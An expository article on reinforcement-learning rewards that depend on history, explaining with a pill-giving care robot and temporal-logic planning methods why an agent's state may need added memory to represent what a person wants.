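# Human rewards that are non-Markovian in an agent's state representation

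## How a person's reward can depend on more than the agent's state

In reinforcement learning, a machine uses numerical rewards to learn how to act over a series of steps. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto describe in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each step, an agent, such as a robot, receives a representation of its environment's state and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward and the environment is in a new state. The process is Markov if the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected sum of rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

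The reward often has to represent what a person wants, and people judge an action partly by what came before it and by events the agent has no record of. In either case, the person's reward may not be a function of the agent's state.

The state representation is the set of features of the world that the agent's model records at each step. The history is the sequence of states and actions up to the present step. A Markov reward, as Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use the term in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A non-Markovian reward also depends on the history. A process with Markov dynamics and a non-Markovian reward is called a decision process with non-Markovian rewards, or NMRDP. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006) change only the reward function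 of the ordinary model, which now takes the whole sequence of states so far as input instead of the latest state.

Whether dynamics or rewards are Markov always depends on the state representation. For dynamics, Sutton and Barto say the Markov property is best seen as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The same holds for rewards. Adding more of the past to the state can make a non-Markovian reward Markov, and removing information can do the reverse. The usual notation obscures this dependence on the representation. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, starts with separate symbols for the state of the world, the agent's observation and the agent's internal state, then notes that the Markov decision process uses one letter for all three, on the assumption that the observation reveals the state of the world.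 Using one letter makes it easy to forget that a person might care about something in the world's state that is missing from the agent's state.

### The state that person and machine share

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. The reward they looked for was therefore a function of the state from the outset. (Many different rewards fit the same behaviour, a difficulty that exists even without any question of memory.)

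Assistance games build on IRL. In an assistance game, a machine helps a person whose reward it does not know, and the machine's payoff is the person's actual reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave the best-known definition in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The reward is a function of the world state, both players' actions and a fixed parameter θ, which encodes what the person wants. At every step, both players observe the current state and each other's actions. Cooperative games in which each player has private observations are extremely hard to solve in general, but this one is much easier because the only private information is θ, which is fixed at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about θ.

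The robot in such a game uses the past only as evidence about θ. Once it knows θ, it does not need the past to work out what an action is worth. The same is true at a much larger scale in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), where an assistant helps a person build a house in a Minecraft-like world with more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant's policy takes in the full history of states and actions because the person's earlier moves are clues to the house they have in mind. The reward, however, is +1 for each correct block placed or broken and −1 for each incorrect one, judged by comparing the present grid of blocks with the goal. No value of θ in this game can express a player's preference for finishing the walls before anyone touches the roof.

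Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, note that past analysis of assistance games assumed that both parties fully observe the state of the world. In their version, each party gets its own partial observations, but the reward is still a function of the current world state. The reward can therefore depend on an event that the person saw and the machine missed, provided that the world state still reflects the event. To represent a preference about the order of events, the modeler has to include that order in the state.

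### One pill, two steps

For example, suppose a care robot's state representation has a single entry, "at the patient's bedside", which stays true throughout. At each of two steps, the robot can give a pill or wait. The person whose wishes it serves values the first pill at +1, a second pill at −5 and waiting at 0. Because there is only one state, a Markov reward consists of two numbers, r(give) and r(wait).

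| What the robot does | Value to the person | Return under a Markov reward |
|---|---|---|
| wait, wait | 0 | r(wait) + r(wait) |
| give, wait | 1 | r(give) + r(wait) |
| wait, give | 1 | r(wait) + r(give) |
| give, give | −4 | r(give) + r(give) |

Giving once must be better than waiting twice, so the first two rows require r(give) to be greater than r(wait). But r(give) must also be less than r(wait), because the first and last rows require giving twice to be worse than waiting twice. No values of r(give) and r(wait) satisfy both conditions.

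Discounting does not remove the conflict. With a factor γ on the second step, the first comparison still reduces to r(give) > r(wait), because the second step is a wait on both sides. The other comparison becomes (1 + γ) r(give) < (1 + γ) r(wait), which reduces to r(give) < r(wait). If the person discounts too, two pills are worth 1 − 5γ, which is positive for γ below 1/5, so giving twice is then no longer worse than never giving. But for any γ above zero, giving twice is still worse than giving once and then waiting, and that comparison also requires r(wait) > r(give). The conflict goes away only at γ = 0, where the second step has no weight.

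A clock is the next thing a designer might try. Let the state record the step number as well, so that the reward can be r₁ at the first step and r₂ at the second. Giving only at the first step beats waiting twice, so r₁(give) > r₁(wait). Giving only at the second step beats waiting twice as well, so r₂(give) > r₂(wait). Add the two inequalities, with any weight on the second, and giving twice comes out better than waiting twice. (If the person discounts so steeply that this is acceptable, the clash is at the second step alone, where a pill is welcome after a wait and unwelcome after a pill, while the clock reads the same in both cases.)

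With the clock, a reward of +1 for giving the pill at the first step and −5 for giving it at the second makes "give, then wait" the best plan, and no plan is better for the person. But the reward is still wrong for other plans in the table. It scores "wait, then give" at −5 where the person's value is +1, so a robot delayed during the first step would withhold the pill altogether.

The state lacks one bit of memory, which records whether the robot has given a pill yet. The bit starts at 0 and turns to 1 when the robot gives a pill. If giving a pill earns +1 while the bit is 0 and −5 while it is 1, and waiting earns 0, the rewards match every row of the table exactly, with or without discounting. An expanded state is the agent's state plus enough memory to make the reward Markov. Thiébaux and colleagues describe the same repair for a robot that should be rewarded only the first time it achieves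 a goal, and planning researchers have automated the construction since 1996. Reward machines are a more recent way to represent the memory. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) describes them as automaton-like structures that hold the memory a multi-stage task requires.

A robot that lacks the bit and has no clock or memory can do no better than give a pill with some fixed probability p at each step. It then delivers exactly one pill with probability 2p(1 − p) and two pills with probability p², for an undiscounted expected value of 2p − 6p². The maximum is 1/6, at p = 1/6, compared with 1 for a robot that has the bit.

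An IRL learner working on the bare state can do worse still. Suppose it observes a nurse who performs the task perfectly, giving one pill and then waiting. The learner has only one state, in which the nurse gives a pill half the time and waits half the time. If it assumes a maximum-entropy policy, in which better actions are more likely but none has zero probability, it will infer that r(give) equals r(wait). A robot that follows the same kind of policy with these rewards gives a pill with probability 1/2 at each step, and its expected value is −1/2. Never giving a pill would be better for the patient.

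A state representation can pass every test of prediction and still be inadequate for the person's reward. The robot at the bedside predicts its next state perfectly, because it is always at the bedside, so the designer would see no sign of a problem in its predictions. The pill problem differs from an older, more familiar one, in which the agent's observations are too poor to tell it where it is. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent looking for a printer in a building where several places look the same. If the agent treats those places as one state, it cannot behave optimally, and any deterministic policy that relies only on the present observation takes infinitely many steps on average. There the dynamics also violate the Markov assumption, so the failure shows up as soon as someone tries to predict the next observation.

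### Where the mismatch comes from

In the pill case, the goal is about a sequence, because the person wants one pill, not a pill at every step. Such goals are common. Thiébaux and colleagues imagine a care robot that is rewarded for making sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, for repeatedly visiting all the rooms of a ward in a given order, or once for each request it answers in time. Conversation is similar, because a good answer is no longer good when it is given for the third time. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the example of a chatbot whose reward depends on the whole conversation, so it keeps a summary of the conversation, such as the user's intent and the things already mentioned.

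In other cases, the person sees an event, or a feature of the world, that the agent's state omits. The person's reward may still be Markov in the state as the person would describe it. Abel and colleagues allow for this when they separate the designer, who may know every detail of the environment, from the agent, which may have a much narrower view. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) call this a mismatch of worldviews and give an example with five cells in a row, where rewards rise from negative on the left to positive on the right. The learner can estimate the reward only from whether the agent is in the middle cell. A teacher demonstrates the best policy, which heads for the right-hand end and stays near it. Judged by that one feature, the demonstration looks identical to the mirror-image policy, which heads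 for the left-hand end and is the worst of the policies they compare.

Haug and colleagues also measure how bad such a mismatch can be. To calculate what they call "teaching risk", they scale the true reward weights to length one and take the length of the part that lies in directions the learner cannot detect, which gives a number from 0 to 1. If the learner matches the teacher perfectly in its own features, the loss in true reward is at most the teaching risk times the distance between the two policies in the full set of features. In the five-cell example, the middle cell has reward zero, so the true reward weights lie entirely in directions the learner cannot detect and the risk is 1. More demonstrations of the same kind do not lower it. Haug and colleagues propose giving the learner new features, as one might add a sensor to a car.

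Designers often introduce this mismatch without noticing. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) treats a robot's camera observations as Markov states, a common simplification in work on imitating demonstrations, and notes that this is not exactly true. It also says that human demonstrators are "inevitably non-Markovian", since they draw on earlier actions and observations, latent preferences and other unrecorded information even when they try not to. This claim about behaviour does not by itself show that the demonstrators' rewards depend on history, but a learner that infers rewards from such behaviour will have to account for history dependence in both the behaviour and the rewards.

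In a harder variant, the person does not see the relevant event either. Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, there is a genocide in a distant country, which the pictures do not show. The person ranks this world about equal to one without the genocide, but would still prefer the one without it. Here the person's answers are a poor guide to the reward, whatever the AI's state contains.

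The last source of mismatch is the person, whose moods, habits and memories change, so the same event can be welcome one day and irritating the next. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) let the reward depend on a hidden quantity that builds up as the person watches the agent. They interpret it as either a feature of the environment that the person can detect but the state leaves out, or a feature of the person's psychology. Their examples include an assistant robot's owner, whose mood and needs vary from day to day, and a holidaymaker whose star rating follows the peak-end rule, a bias by which people judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end.

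Economists have studied the same dependence on history in terms of tastes and habits. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) considers a decision maker whose preferences may depend on the entire past even though the physical state is Markov, and looks for the smallest memory that can represent those preferences. It merges two histories when they end in the same physical state, the decision maker is indifferent between them under every common plan for the future, and both conditions still hold after every common next step. By this test the pill robot cannot merge "gave" with "waited", because the plan "give now" has a different value after each. Under further conditions, the memory splits into one part for beliefs and another for tastes. This split matters when inferring a reward from behaviour, because a person who refuses a second pill may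 dislike it or may only believe that the first one is still working.

In Haskell's model, preferences may change, but the rule by which they change is fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) instead uses a family of reward functions, indexed by the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, which can score the same transition differently. The AI's actions can also change which of these functions applies to the person. A record of the person's mood would then identify the current reward function, but it would not determine whether the AI should please the person as they are now or as its influence will make them.

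### Forgotten events and events never observed

Memory solves the pill problem because the robot itself gave the first pill, so the event is in the robot's history even though the state representation didn't keep it. Memory would not help if someone else had given that pill without the robot observing it.

Suppose there is a probability q that a nurse gave the patient the pill before the robot arrived and left no trace. If the robot now gives a pill, it earns +1 with probability 1 − q and −5 with probability q, so the expected reward is 1 − 6q. This is positive only when q is below 1/6. Above that, the robot should wait, and the patient will get no pill on days when the nurse hasn't given one.

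Remembering its own observations would not help the robot. "No trace" means that everything the robot could have observed before it acts is equally likely whether or not the nurse came. Even with a complete recording of its past, the probability that the nurse came would therefore still be q, and the robot's highest possible average reward would be the larger of 1 − 6q and 0. A robot that knew what the nurse had done would give the pill exactly when needed, for an average reward of 1 − q. At q = 1/6, the difference is 5/6 of a pill's value.

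In an appendix, Early and colleagues state the corresponding limit on their method, which is that the hidden information must be a function of the earlier states and actions and must not influence later states. They picture a second system that "spectates" on the environment, and add that it is a matter of taste whether one places the hidden information in the person's mind or in the environment where only the person can see it. This holds within their formula, which updates the hidden quantity from recorded states and actions alone. The nurse's untraced pill is in the environment and visible to the person, but it falls outside the formula because nothing the robot recorded determines it. A patient's bad mood fits the formula if the cause is that the robot brought breakfast late twice this week, which the robot can remember, but not if the cause was a telephone call.

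Feedback after an action can make up for some of what memory misses. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) considers a user whose preferences switch at most K times over T rounds. If an agent never uses feedback after acting, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to T, because its histories look the same before and after a switch. If feedback reveals the correct action each time, the agent makes at most one mistake per switch. Such feedback is useful when a preference lasts for many rounds after the mistake that exposed it. It does little for the pill robot if the nurse's visits are independent from day to day, because a complaint arrives after the surplus dose and the robot can use it only to improve its estimate of q.

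Suppose now that the nurse signs a chart in the corridor, and the robot reads it on its way in. The robot can't see the chart from the bedside, so if it acts only on its present state, it does no better than before. But its history now includes whether the chart was signed, so it only needs to remember one bit, which is 1 if the chart is signed or the robot has given a pill. With this bit added to the state, the person's reward is Markov again, and the robot earns the full 1 − q.

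Real charts fall between the two cases. Suppose the nurse gives the pill on half of all days and, after giving it, signs the chart with probability c. If the chart is unsigned, the probability that the patient has had the pill is (1 − c)/(2 − c). The robot should give the pill only if this probability is below 1/6, which requires c above 0.8. If c is lower, the robot should wait even when the chart is blank.

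## Rewarding histories in planning, 1996 to 2006

A designer can find the missing bit in the pill problem by hand, but this gets much harder when the person cares about deadlines, the order of events and several requests at once. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) proposed automating the work. The designer uses temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, to specify which behaviours deserve a reward. An algorithm then builds a Markov decision process with enough memory to give those rewards. They worked in decision-theoretic planning, in which a program knows how the environment behaves and calculates a policy instead of learning one by trial and error.

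### The same rewards on a larger set of states

In an NMRDP, as Thiébaux and colleagues define it, the agent's reward at step i, R(s₀, …, sᵢ), can depend on the whole sequence of states it has passed through, and so can its policy.

This reward function takes states but not actions as input, so the bedside robot's state would have to record whether the robot has just given a pill. Later definitions often include actions in the history too. *Do It for HER* (2026), which specifies tasks for learning agents in temporal logic, includes them and still credits the model to the 1996 paper.

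Besides the care robot with its eight-hourly pill, Thiébaux and colleagues give a two-state example in which the agent earns a reward the first time a proposition p is true and never again. (A proposition is a named condition that is true or false at each step.) In s₀, p is false. Action a moves the agent to s₁ with probability 0.1 and action b does so with probability 0.5; otherwise the agent stays where it is. In s₁, p is true, and the agent can stay or go back to s₀. Whether s₁ earns a reward depends on whether the agent has been there before, so an equivalent Markov process needs two copies of each state. With a reward of 1, they are:

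| Expanded state | Original state | Was p true at an earlier step? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀′ | s₀ | no | 0 |
| s₁′ | s₁ | no | 1 |
| s₂′ | s₀ | yes | 0 |
| s₃′ | s₁ | yes | 0 |

The agent starts in s₀′ and passes through s₁′. From there, staying leads to s₃′ and going back leads to s₂′, and the agent can never return to s₀′ or s₁′.

In this example, remembering whether p has been true doesn't change the best plan, which is to choose b until p comes true. After that, the agent's actions don't affect its reward. Memory does matter if the agent also earns 0.1 for every step it spends in s₀, with γ = 0.9. Before p has been true, b is the better action in s₀ because it brings the reward of 1 sooner. Afterwards, a is better because it is more likely to leave the agent in s₀. This policy has a value of about 1.68 from the start. A policy that depends only on whether the agent is in s₀ or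 s₁ has a value of at most about 1.52, even if it randomizes between a and b in the best proportion.

Thiébaux and colleagues adapt from the 1996 paper a definition of when an expanded process is equivalent to the original. There must be a map τ from expanded states to original states that meets four conditions:

1. τ takes the expanded start state to the original start state.
2. Each expanded state offers the same actions as its original state.
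3. If the original process can move from s to t, then every copy of s leads to exactly one copy of t, and every action has the same probability of making that move as in the original.
4. Along any possible sequence, the reward at each expanded state equals the reward that the original process gives for the history up to that step.

The first three conditions pair each possible sequence of original states with exactly one sequence of expanded states that has the same probability. The history fully determines the memory, which has no influence on what happens next. The fourth condition makes the rewards on paired sequences equal. A policy that depends only on the expanded state therefore has the same value as the corresponding history-dependent policy in the original process.

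An optimal policy for the expanded process is therefore also optimal for the original. Histories in the two processes match one to one, so an agent could follow any history-dependent policy for the original in the expanded process and earn the same value. But a discounted Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and no history-dependent policy can beat it. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) relies on the same equivalence to prove its own optimality result.

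### Formulas about the past

The definition says when an expanded process is good enough, but not how to find one. For that, the planners needed a finite description of the reward function, because there are infinitely many histories to score. Bacchus and his co-authors used a temporal logic of the past. It adds two operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- "previously f" is true if f was true one step ago.
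- "f since g" is true if g was true at some step up to now and f has been true at every step after that.

Other useful operators follow from these. "Once g", meaning that g is true now or was true at some earlier step, is short for "true since g". The designer then lists pairs of a formula and a number, and the reward at each step is the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true of the history so far. If "given" is true whenever the robot has just given a pill, the preferences in the pill problem take two lines:

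- given and not previously (once given): +1
- given and previously (once given): −5

The same language can express a goal that is rewarded only if it is achieved within k steps of a request, or at most once every k steps. However, Thiébaux and colleagues note that no formula of this logic picks out the sequences of even length in which p is always true, or those with equal numbers of steps to the left and to the right. They decline to guess how much this matters for planning. Some ordinary wishes do fall outside the logic. For example, no fixed formula can express the wish that two children have had equally many turns if the number of turns is unlimited, because that requires an unlimited count.

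To turn formulas into memory, the algorithm uses the fact that "f since g" is true now exactly when g is true now, or f is true now and "f since g" was true one step ago. Any formula about the past can be split this way into a condition on the present state and a condition on the history up to the previous step. Regression uses the present state to work out what must have been true one step earlier. For example, if the robot has just given a pill, regressing the formula for the first pill gives "not (once given)". If it has not, regression gives "false", because no earlier history could earn the reward now. The algorithm therefore only needs to remember whether "once given" is true. It derives this bit mechanically from the formula, so the designer no longer has to think of it.

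### Three ways to store the past

The 1996 work offered two translations from formulas to an expanded process. The simple one labels each expanded state with the truth of every subformula of every reward formula. It is quick to set up but stores unnecessary distinctions. Suppose the robot acts once an hour and earns a reward for a pill only if it gave none in the previous seven hours. If the formula mentions each of those hours separately, the labels record whether the robot gave a pill in each one, which makes 2⁷ = 128 possible memories. Eight are enough, because the reward depends only on whether the last pill was one, two, three, four, five, six, seven or more than seven hours ago.

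The minimal translation tries to avoid this waste. Before building anything, it goes repeatedly through all the states of the original process and uses regression to find which formulas could still affect a later reward from each one. Thiébaux and colleagues give the example of a process that gives a reward whenever q is true and p was true two steps earlier. In one of its states, p is true, q is false and no action has any effect. Since q can never become true from there, the minimal translation stops tracking p, while the simple one keeps tracking it. In the worst case, both the memory and the number of passes needed for this preparation are exponential in the length of the formulas.

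If the reward depends on whether f was true exactly k steps ago, the agent has to remember the last k values of f, because each will affect a later reward. Even the smallest equivalent process can then be 2ᵏ times as large as the original.

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997), in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, took a different route a year later. Planning problems usually come as a list of variables, and n true-or-false variables already make 2ⁿ states, so any method that lists the states is in trouble before memory enters. Their structured translation adds more variables to the list. Each tracks one temporal subformula and has a rule for updating it from the previous step. For the formula "once (p since (q or previously r))", three new variables are enough:

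- t₁: previously, the whole formula was true.
- t₂: previously, "p since (q or previously r)" was true.
- t₃: previously, r was true.

The reward condition then becomes "q or t₃ or (p and t₂) or t₁", which refers only to the present values of the variables.

| Translation | What it remembers | Work before solving | Resulting process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (1996) | The truth of every subformula | Little | Much larger than necessary |
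| Minimal (1996) | Formulas that can still affect a reward | Up to exponential in formula length | Meant to be the smallest possible |
| Structured (1997) | One variable per temporal subformula | Little; at most one variable per temporal operator | Also large, but the planner never lists its states |

The structured translation adds the same variables to every state, including states where they are useless, and relies on the planner to ignore them there. Bacchus and colleagues argued that this could work better than a minimal translation. Suppose a robot earns a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. In bad weather, delivery may be so risky that no good policy attempts it. A planner that finds this while computing the policy can ignore when the order came in. The minimal translation has to keep track of that time, because it must preserve the rewards of every policy,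 including bad ones. Bacchus and colleagues also warned that some optimal policies need the exact timing of many past events and may have no compact description.

### Rewriting the formula during the search

Around 2000, planners were having success with methods that search forward from the start state, build only the states they encounter and can return a usable policy whenever time runs out. The minimal translation may use up the time before the search begins, and the simple translation produces too many states for these methods. Thiébaux, Kabanza and Slaney (2002), in *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards*, therefore replaced formulas about the past with formulas about the future. They added a symbol, $, which means "the reward is received now".

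In this language, a reward for the first time p is true is written "not p, until (p and $)". The "until" is weak, so p need never become true. At each new state, the algorithm uses a technique called progression to rewrite the formula into what must be true from the next step on. It first assumes no reward at the present step. If the rewritten formula is a contradiction, the algorithm gives the reward and redoes the rewrite with the reward included.

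In the two-state example, the formula stays unchanged in s₀ as long as p is false. On the first visit to s₁, p is true, so "not p" fails and the formula can only be satisfied if $ is true. The algorithm gives the reward and the formula becomes "true", so neither s₀ nor s₁ is rewarded from then on. The remaining formula serves as the memory. Pairing the two states with the two possible formulas gives the same four expanded states as before, but the search creates each one only when it reaches it.

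Which style is more natural depends on what the designer wants to reward. Thiébaux and colleagues suggest that giving children a strawberry dessert because they have been good all day is a reward for past behaviour, whereas promising them a film if they tidy their room looks ahead. The future style also allows mistakes that are impossible in the past style. A designer could write "if p is true at the next step, $", which makes a reward now depend on something that has not happened yet. The algorithm does not give the reward, and if p then comes true, the formula becomes a contradiction. The program then raises an error and shows the user the sequence that caused it. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, later remarked that this language had been little used elsewhere and had more complicated semantics, and they replaced it with logics over finite sequences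 and automata.

Progression does not always give the smallest process, and Thiébaux and colleagues define precisely what it does give. An equivalent process is minimal if the agent can reach every expanded state and no two copies of the same original state promise the same rewards for every continuation that can actually happen. It is blind minimal if no two copies promise the same rewards for every continuation whatsoever, possible or not. Suppose a command earns a reward if q is true exactly k steps later, but q can never be true k steps after the command. A minimal process ignores the command. A blind-minimal one keeps counting the steps, because a method that builds states as it goes cannot see that the wait is pointless. (In practice, the program simplifies formulas without checking fully whether two of them are equivalent, so it only approximates blind minimality.)

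Merging histories that cannot lead to different rewards gives a planner fewer states to handle, with no drawback. It also means that two formulas that agree on every possible history yield the same minimal process and the same optimal policies, so no one could infer from the behaviour which of the two formulas was used.

### What decided the winner

The two papers from the 1990s reported no implementation. Gretton, Price and Thiébaux (2003), in *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards*, put all the translations into one program, NMRDPP, and ran the first comparison. They tested them on four hand-made families of problems, each with n propositions, and on randomly generated problems. They varied how orderly and uncertain the dynamics were, which behaviours earned rewards, and how they wrote the formulas.

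Changing the dynamics rarely changed the ranking of the methods. The kind of reward had much more effect, as their results for the hand-made problems with up to 12 propositions show:

| Reward for | Growth of the smallest expanded process | Fastest method | Slowest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first time all n propositions are true | Constant factor | Structured, with a check for reachable states | Minimal |
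| The n propositions in sequence from the start | Proportional to n | Progression | Structured |
| Any proposition followed at once by the next in the list | Polynomial in n | Structured | Progression |
| All n propositions having been true n steps ago | 2ⁿ | Structured | Minimal |

The structured method was nearly always the fastest until it ran out of memory, as it did on the last of these rewards for larger n. It was slow on long sequences of events because all the past-time methods break a formula into pieces and then have to work out the order again, while progression keeps the order by taking the events one at a time.

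The wording of a reward formula also affected how long the problem took to solve. "All the propositions were true n steps ago" and "each proposition was true n steps ago" describe the same behaviour, but the second has n times as many temporal subformulas and took longer. A designer can therefore write down correctly what a person wants and still make the problem much harder through the choice of formula.

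For rewards that follow a request, the best method depended on whether the goal or the request was impossible. When the agent could never achieve the goal, the past-time methods did well, while progression wasted effort tracking it. When the request could never arrive, progression did better because it never started tracking the goal, while the past-time methods still had to process the request. The pattern was the same when the goal or the request was possible but not worth pursuing. The structured method came to ignore such a goal, and progression came to ignore such a request. The minimal translation could ignore neither, as the 1997 argument about bad weather had implied.

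Gretton and colleagues ruled out the simple translation because it was often ten times slower than the minimal one, and shrinking its output afterwards did not help much. They also found that the minimal translation does not always produce a minimal process. When n separate formulas all carry the same reward, it distinguishes histories by which formula was true, even if the total reward is the same. In one such test, its process grew in proportion to n, while the process produced by progression was never more than three times the size of the original.

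The 2006 paper adds a more realistic problem than these artificial ones, in which an elevator takes passengers to their floors. In the harder version, the elevator earns 50 for each passenger served, plus smaller amounts for making a non-stop trip, for travelling in only one direction and for keeping a supervisor in the elevator with a passenger who needs one. The simple and structured methods soon ran out of memory on this version, and progression was the fastest. In the easier version, which rewards only the service itself, the minimal translation produced a process as large as the simple translation did, so the earlier results against the simple translation do not hold for every problem. All the methods could handle only very small buildings, whereas in 2000 a classical planner had solved the harder version as an ordinary goal-reaching problem, with 20 passengers and 40 floors, in about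 1,000 seconds on a much weaker computer.

### What the planner already knows

All of these methods start from a reward that someone has already written as formulas and numbers. They translate the formulas faithfully but cannot detect when the formulas misrepresent what the person wants, except that progression raises an error when a future-time formula contradicts itself. Nobody in this line of work asked patients or lift passengers what they preferred, and researchers began to learn history-dependent rewards from people's judgements only much later.

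The planner also has the probability of every outcome of every action. The minimal translation requires at least the set of possible transitions between states, which it uses to determine what the agent can safely forget. If the designer wrongly leaves out a transition, the translation may discard memory that a later reward depends on.

The final assumption is that the agent fully observes the state and the state records every proposition in the formulas, so the agent can always compute the memory from what it has seen. The nurse's untraced pill breaks this assumption. "Once given" remains false, so the expanded process gives the robot +1 for what is really a second dose. The equivalence theorem still holds, and the policy is optimal for the reward as the formulas define it.

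## Temporal-logic tasks for learning agents, 2017 to 2025

A reinforcement learner starts without the model of its environment that the planners of the 1990s had, and the person who sets its rewards often lacks one too. This matters because the right rewards can depend on probabilities that nobody has measured. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two routes to a goal. The dirty route always passes through a bad state for one step. The risky route leaves the agent stuck in a bad state for ever with probability p, and otherwise avoids bad states. The designer wants the best chance of reaching the goal without entering a bad state, so the risky route is better for every p below 1.

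Suppose the goal earns +1, each step in a bad state incurs a penalty of r, and γ = 0.8. The total penalty for being stuck forever is then r(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 5r. If the probability p of getting stuck on the risky route is 0.1, the agent takes that route for any r above 0.16. If p is 0.3, the expected penalty is 1.5r on the risky route and r on the dirty one, so raising r only makes the risky route less attractive. When p is 0.2 or higher, no value of r makes the agent take the risky route.

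One bit of memory solves this problem, as it did for the pill. If the agent's state records whether it has touched a bad state, the designer can pay +1 for reaching the goal without having touched one, and 0 otherwise. The risky route is then optimal for every p below 1. Littman and colleagues compare a reward function to a program that should work on every input, where the input is the environment. They suggest writing the task in temporal logic and deriving the memory and the rewards from the formula.

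### From a formula to a product process

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes infinite runs. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has four main operators:

- "next f": f is true at the next step.
- "eventually f": f is true now or at some later step.
- "always f": f is true now and at every later step.
- "f until g": g is true now or at some later step, and f is true at every step before that.

The task with two routes is written "not bad until goal". LTLf uses the same operators for finite runs. The last step of a finite run has no successor, so "next f" is false there for any f. "Weak next f" is true if f is true at the next step or there is no next step.

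Brafman and colleagues used LTLf and a stronger logic, LDLf, which adds regular expressions. LDLf can express the even-length pattern that the past-time logic of 1996 could not, but it cannot express patterns that require unlimited counting.

Let "given" be true at a step where the robot gives a pill. In LTLf, "give the pill once and never again" is:

eventually given, and always (if given, then weak next always not given)

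With the ordinary "next", a robot that gave its only pill at the last step would fail. A shorter formula, "eventually (given and weak next always not given)", wrongly allows several pills. It is true of every finite run with at least one pill, since one of the pills has to be the last.

A program can compile any such formula into a finite automaton, which reads the propositions step by step and moves between a fixed set of nodes. The automaton accepts a run if it finishes in an accepting node. The pill formula needs three:

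| Node | Pills so far | Accepting? | Next node after a pill | Next node after a wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | no | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | one | yes | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | two or more | no | 2 | 2 |

In the worst case, the number of nodes in the automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but Brafman and colleagues say most automata are a manageable size.

The product process pairs the agent's state with the automaton's node. When the agent acts, its state changes with the same probabilities as before, and the node changes according to the propositions true at that step. The bedside robot has one state and the automaton has three nodes, so the product has three states. If the person has several wishes, each formula gets its own automaton, and a new wish adds another without changing the others. Brafman and colleagues proved that if each automaton is as small as possible, the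 combined automaton is too, provided that it keeps the rewards for different formulas separate. Their proof covers every sequence of propositions, including those the environment can never produce, so it doesn't capture the reductions in size that the minimal translation of 1996 was meant to achieve.

The designer must also decide when to pay. In the basic version, the agent earns the formula's reward at every step where the run so far satisfies it. In a variant, the agent has a "stop" action that makes a proposition "done" true, and only complete runs earn rewards. For the two-step pill problem, the choice makes a large difference:

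| What the robot does | Value to the person | +1 at each step where the run so far satisfies the formula | +1 if the complete run satisfies it | The same, and −4 for a complete run with two pills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait, wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| give, wait | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| wait, give | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| give, give | −4 | 1 | 0 | −4 |

The basic version gives reward for every step spent in node 1, so a double dose scores as much as a single late one. Rewarding complete runs instead corrects this but makes a double dose no worse than no pill. To match the person's values, the designer needs another formula, "eventually (given and next eventually given)", with a reward of −4. Someone has to choose that number, because the logic only identifies which runs are bad.

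### The restraining bolt

An ordinary learning algorithm can work on the product process without knowing the transition probabilities or the formula, as long as it receives the current node and the rewards. In the work described so far, the automaton read propositions that the agent could also observe. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) removed that requirement. The name comes from *Star Wars*, where droid owners fit a bolt to restrict what a droid does. The bolt in the paper is a monitor with its own sensors, a list of LTLf or LDLf formulas about what those sensors detect, and a reward for each formula. The agent has different features and earns a separate reward for its normal job.

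One example agent is a robot waiter at a cocktail party that earns a reward for each delivery. Its state includes its own position and the locations of the drinks, snacks and people, but not who each person is or what they have already had, so by itself it learns only to bring one item to any person by the shortest path. The restraining bolt requires it to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. To apply this rule, the bolt tracks each guest's identity, age and items received.

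After each action, the robot reads its own features of the world and the bolt reads different ones. The bolt then advances its automata and sends the robot their current nodes and any rewards earned. The robot adds the nodes to its state and learns from the sum of its own rewards and the bolt's. It never sees the guests' ages or the formulas. Nobody has to write down how the two sets of features are related, because both describe the same world and the robot learns from what happens in it. By the main theorem, the robot can learn an optimal policy for the combined task from its own features and the nodes alone.

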